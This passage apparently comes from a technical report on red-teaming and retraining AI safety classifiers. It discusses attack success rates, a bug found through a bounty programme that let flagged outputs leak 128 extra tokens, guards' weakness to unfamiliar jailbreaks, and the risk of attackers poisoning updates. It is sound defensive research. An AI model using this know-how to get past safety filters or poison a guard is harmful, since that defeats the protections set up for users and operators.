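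Suppose these attacks succeed 20%, 45%, 50%, 40% and 30% of the time. The second figure shows that an attacker can recover most of the difference between the first and third by training a substitute, so secrecy is less valuable than those two figures alone would suggest. The fourth shows that a new prompt would stop only a fifth of the attacks that worked after a leak, if the old prompt was equally weak. The tester should also run the attacks with no soft prompt in place, because an attack that fails even then can't be used to measure the defence.

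The tester should measure false positives on at least two test sets, one of ordinary traffic and one of harmless messages that resemble harmful ones. Both sets should run through the assembled pipeline at the same threshold used in the attack tests.

Finally, the test must use the component that the operator runs. A checksum for the soft prompt isn't enough to confirm this, because the result also depends on the base model, the tokenizer, the input template, the label words and the threshold. The tester should record all of these and compare them with what the server has loaded. The test should also cover the surrounding software. In the bounty programme by Sharma and colleagues, a test of the classifier alone would have missed a programming error that let users receive up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier had flagged an answer. This error caused one apparent universal jailbreak.

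A complete test would cost far more than training the prompt. For a small organisation with an agile classifier, a reasonable minimum would be one attack that includes the prompt, one query-only search, and both false-positive measurements.

### Retraining after each attack

Developers can also accept that attackers will find weaknesses, and try to fix each one quickly. Small trained components suit this approach because they can be retrained quickly. One of Kanwat's LoRA training runs took about 17 minutes on a single consumer graphics card, and training a soft prompt on 80 examples would also need little computation.

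Yang, Fu and colleagues (2025) automated the process in *AdaptiveGuard*. Their guard, a version of GPT-2 with 137 million parameters, flags messages unusually far from its training data as possible new attacks and learns from them through LoRA updates. It reached its best performance on a new kind of attack after a median of two update steps and kept an F1 score of about 0.85 on familiar prompts. Their test of Llama Guard shows why guards need updates. It blocked 72% of plainly worded harmful prompts, but only 12% to 50% when the prompts used three unfamiliar kinds of jailbreak.

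These figures show how quickly a guard can learn to block an attack once it has been detected. The benefit depends on how quickly the attacker finds another. Suppose the attacker needs A hours to find a working attack and the defender needs D hours to detect and fix it. If the attacker starts a new search after each fix, they have a working attack D / (A + D) of the time.

| Time to find an attack | Time to notice and fix it | Share of time with a working attack |
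|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 24 hours | 99.7% |
| 30 hours | 24 hours | 44% |
| 30 hours | 1 hour | 3% |

It took thirty hours to find the one high-risk vulnerability in the final constitutional classifier system. So retraining works best for a guard that is already hard to break, and helps little for one that a few hundred automated queries can break. Hiding the filter's score and limiting the number of attempts both lengthen the search, which makes retraining more useful.

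The 17 minutes of training are also probably a small part of D. Someone first has to notice the attack, which is difficult when the filter has classified it as harmless. They then have to label examples, retrain the filter, and check for new errors. Yang and colleagues shorten the first step by flagging unusual messages, but an attack written in ordinary language may not look unusual. Skipping human review is also risky, because attackers could send unusual messages to poison the next update.

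Fast retraining alone is not enough if the attacker adapts, since Kanwat's guided search usually beat the guard even after retraining. A soft prompt may gain less than LoRA from each round of retraining, because attacks that work mainly through the frozen layers may still work after the prompt is retrained.

Retraining is still worth doing because many attackers copy published methods, and an update can stop those copies within hours. An operator who relies on retraining should test each new version against every past attack, because a later fix can undo an earlier one, as happened with Arif and colleagues' safety patches. The operator should also run a new adaptive search for attacks before releasing each version. If each search succeeds about as easily as the last, the operator should change the base model or add a different kind of filter instead of training another prompt.
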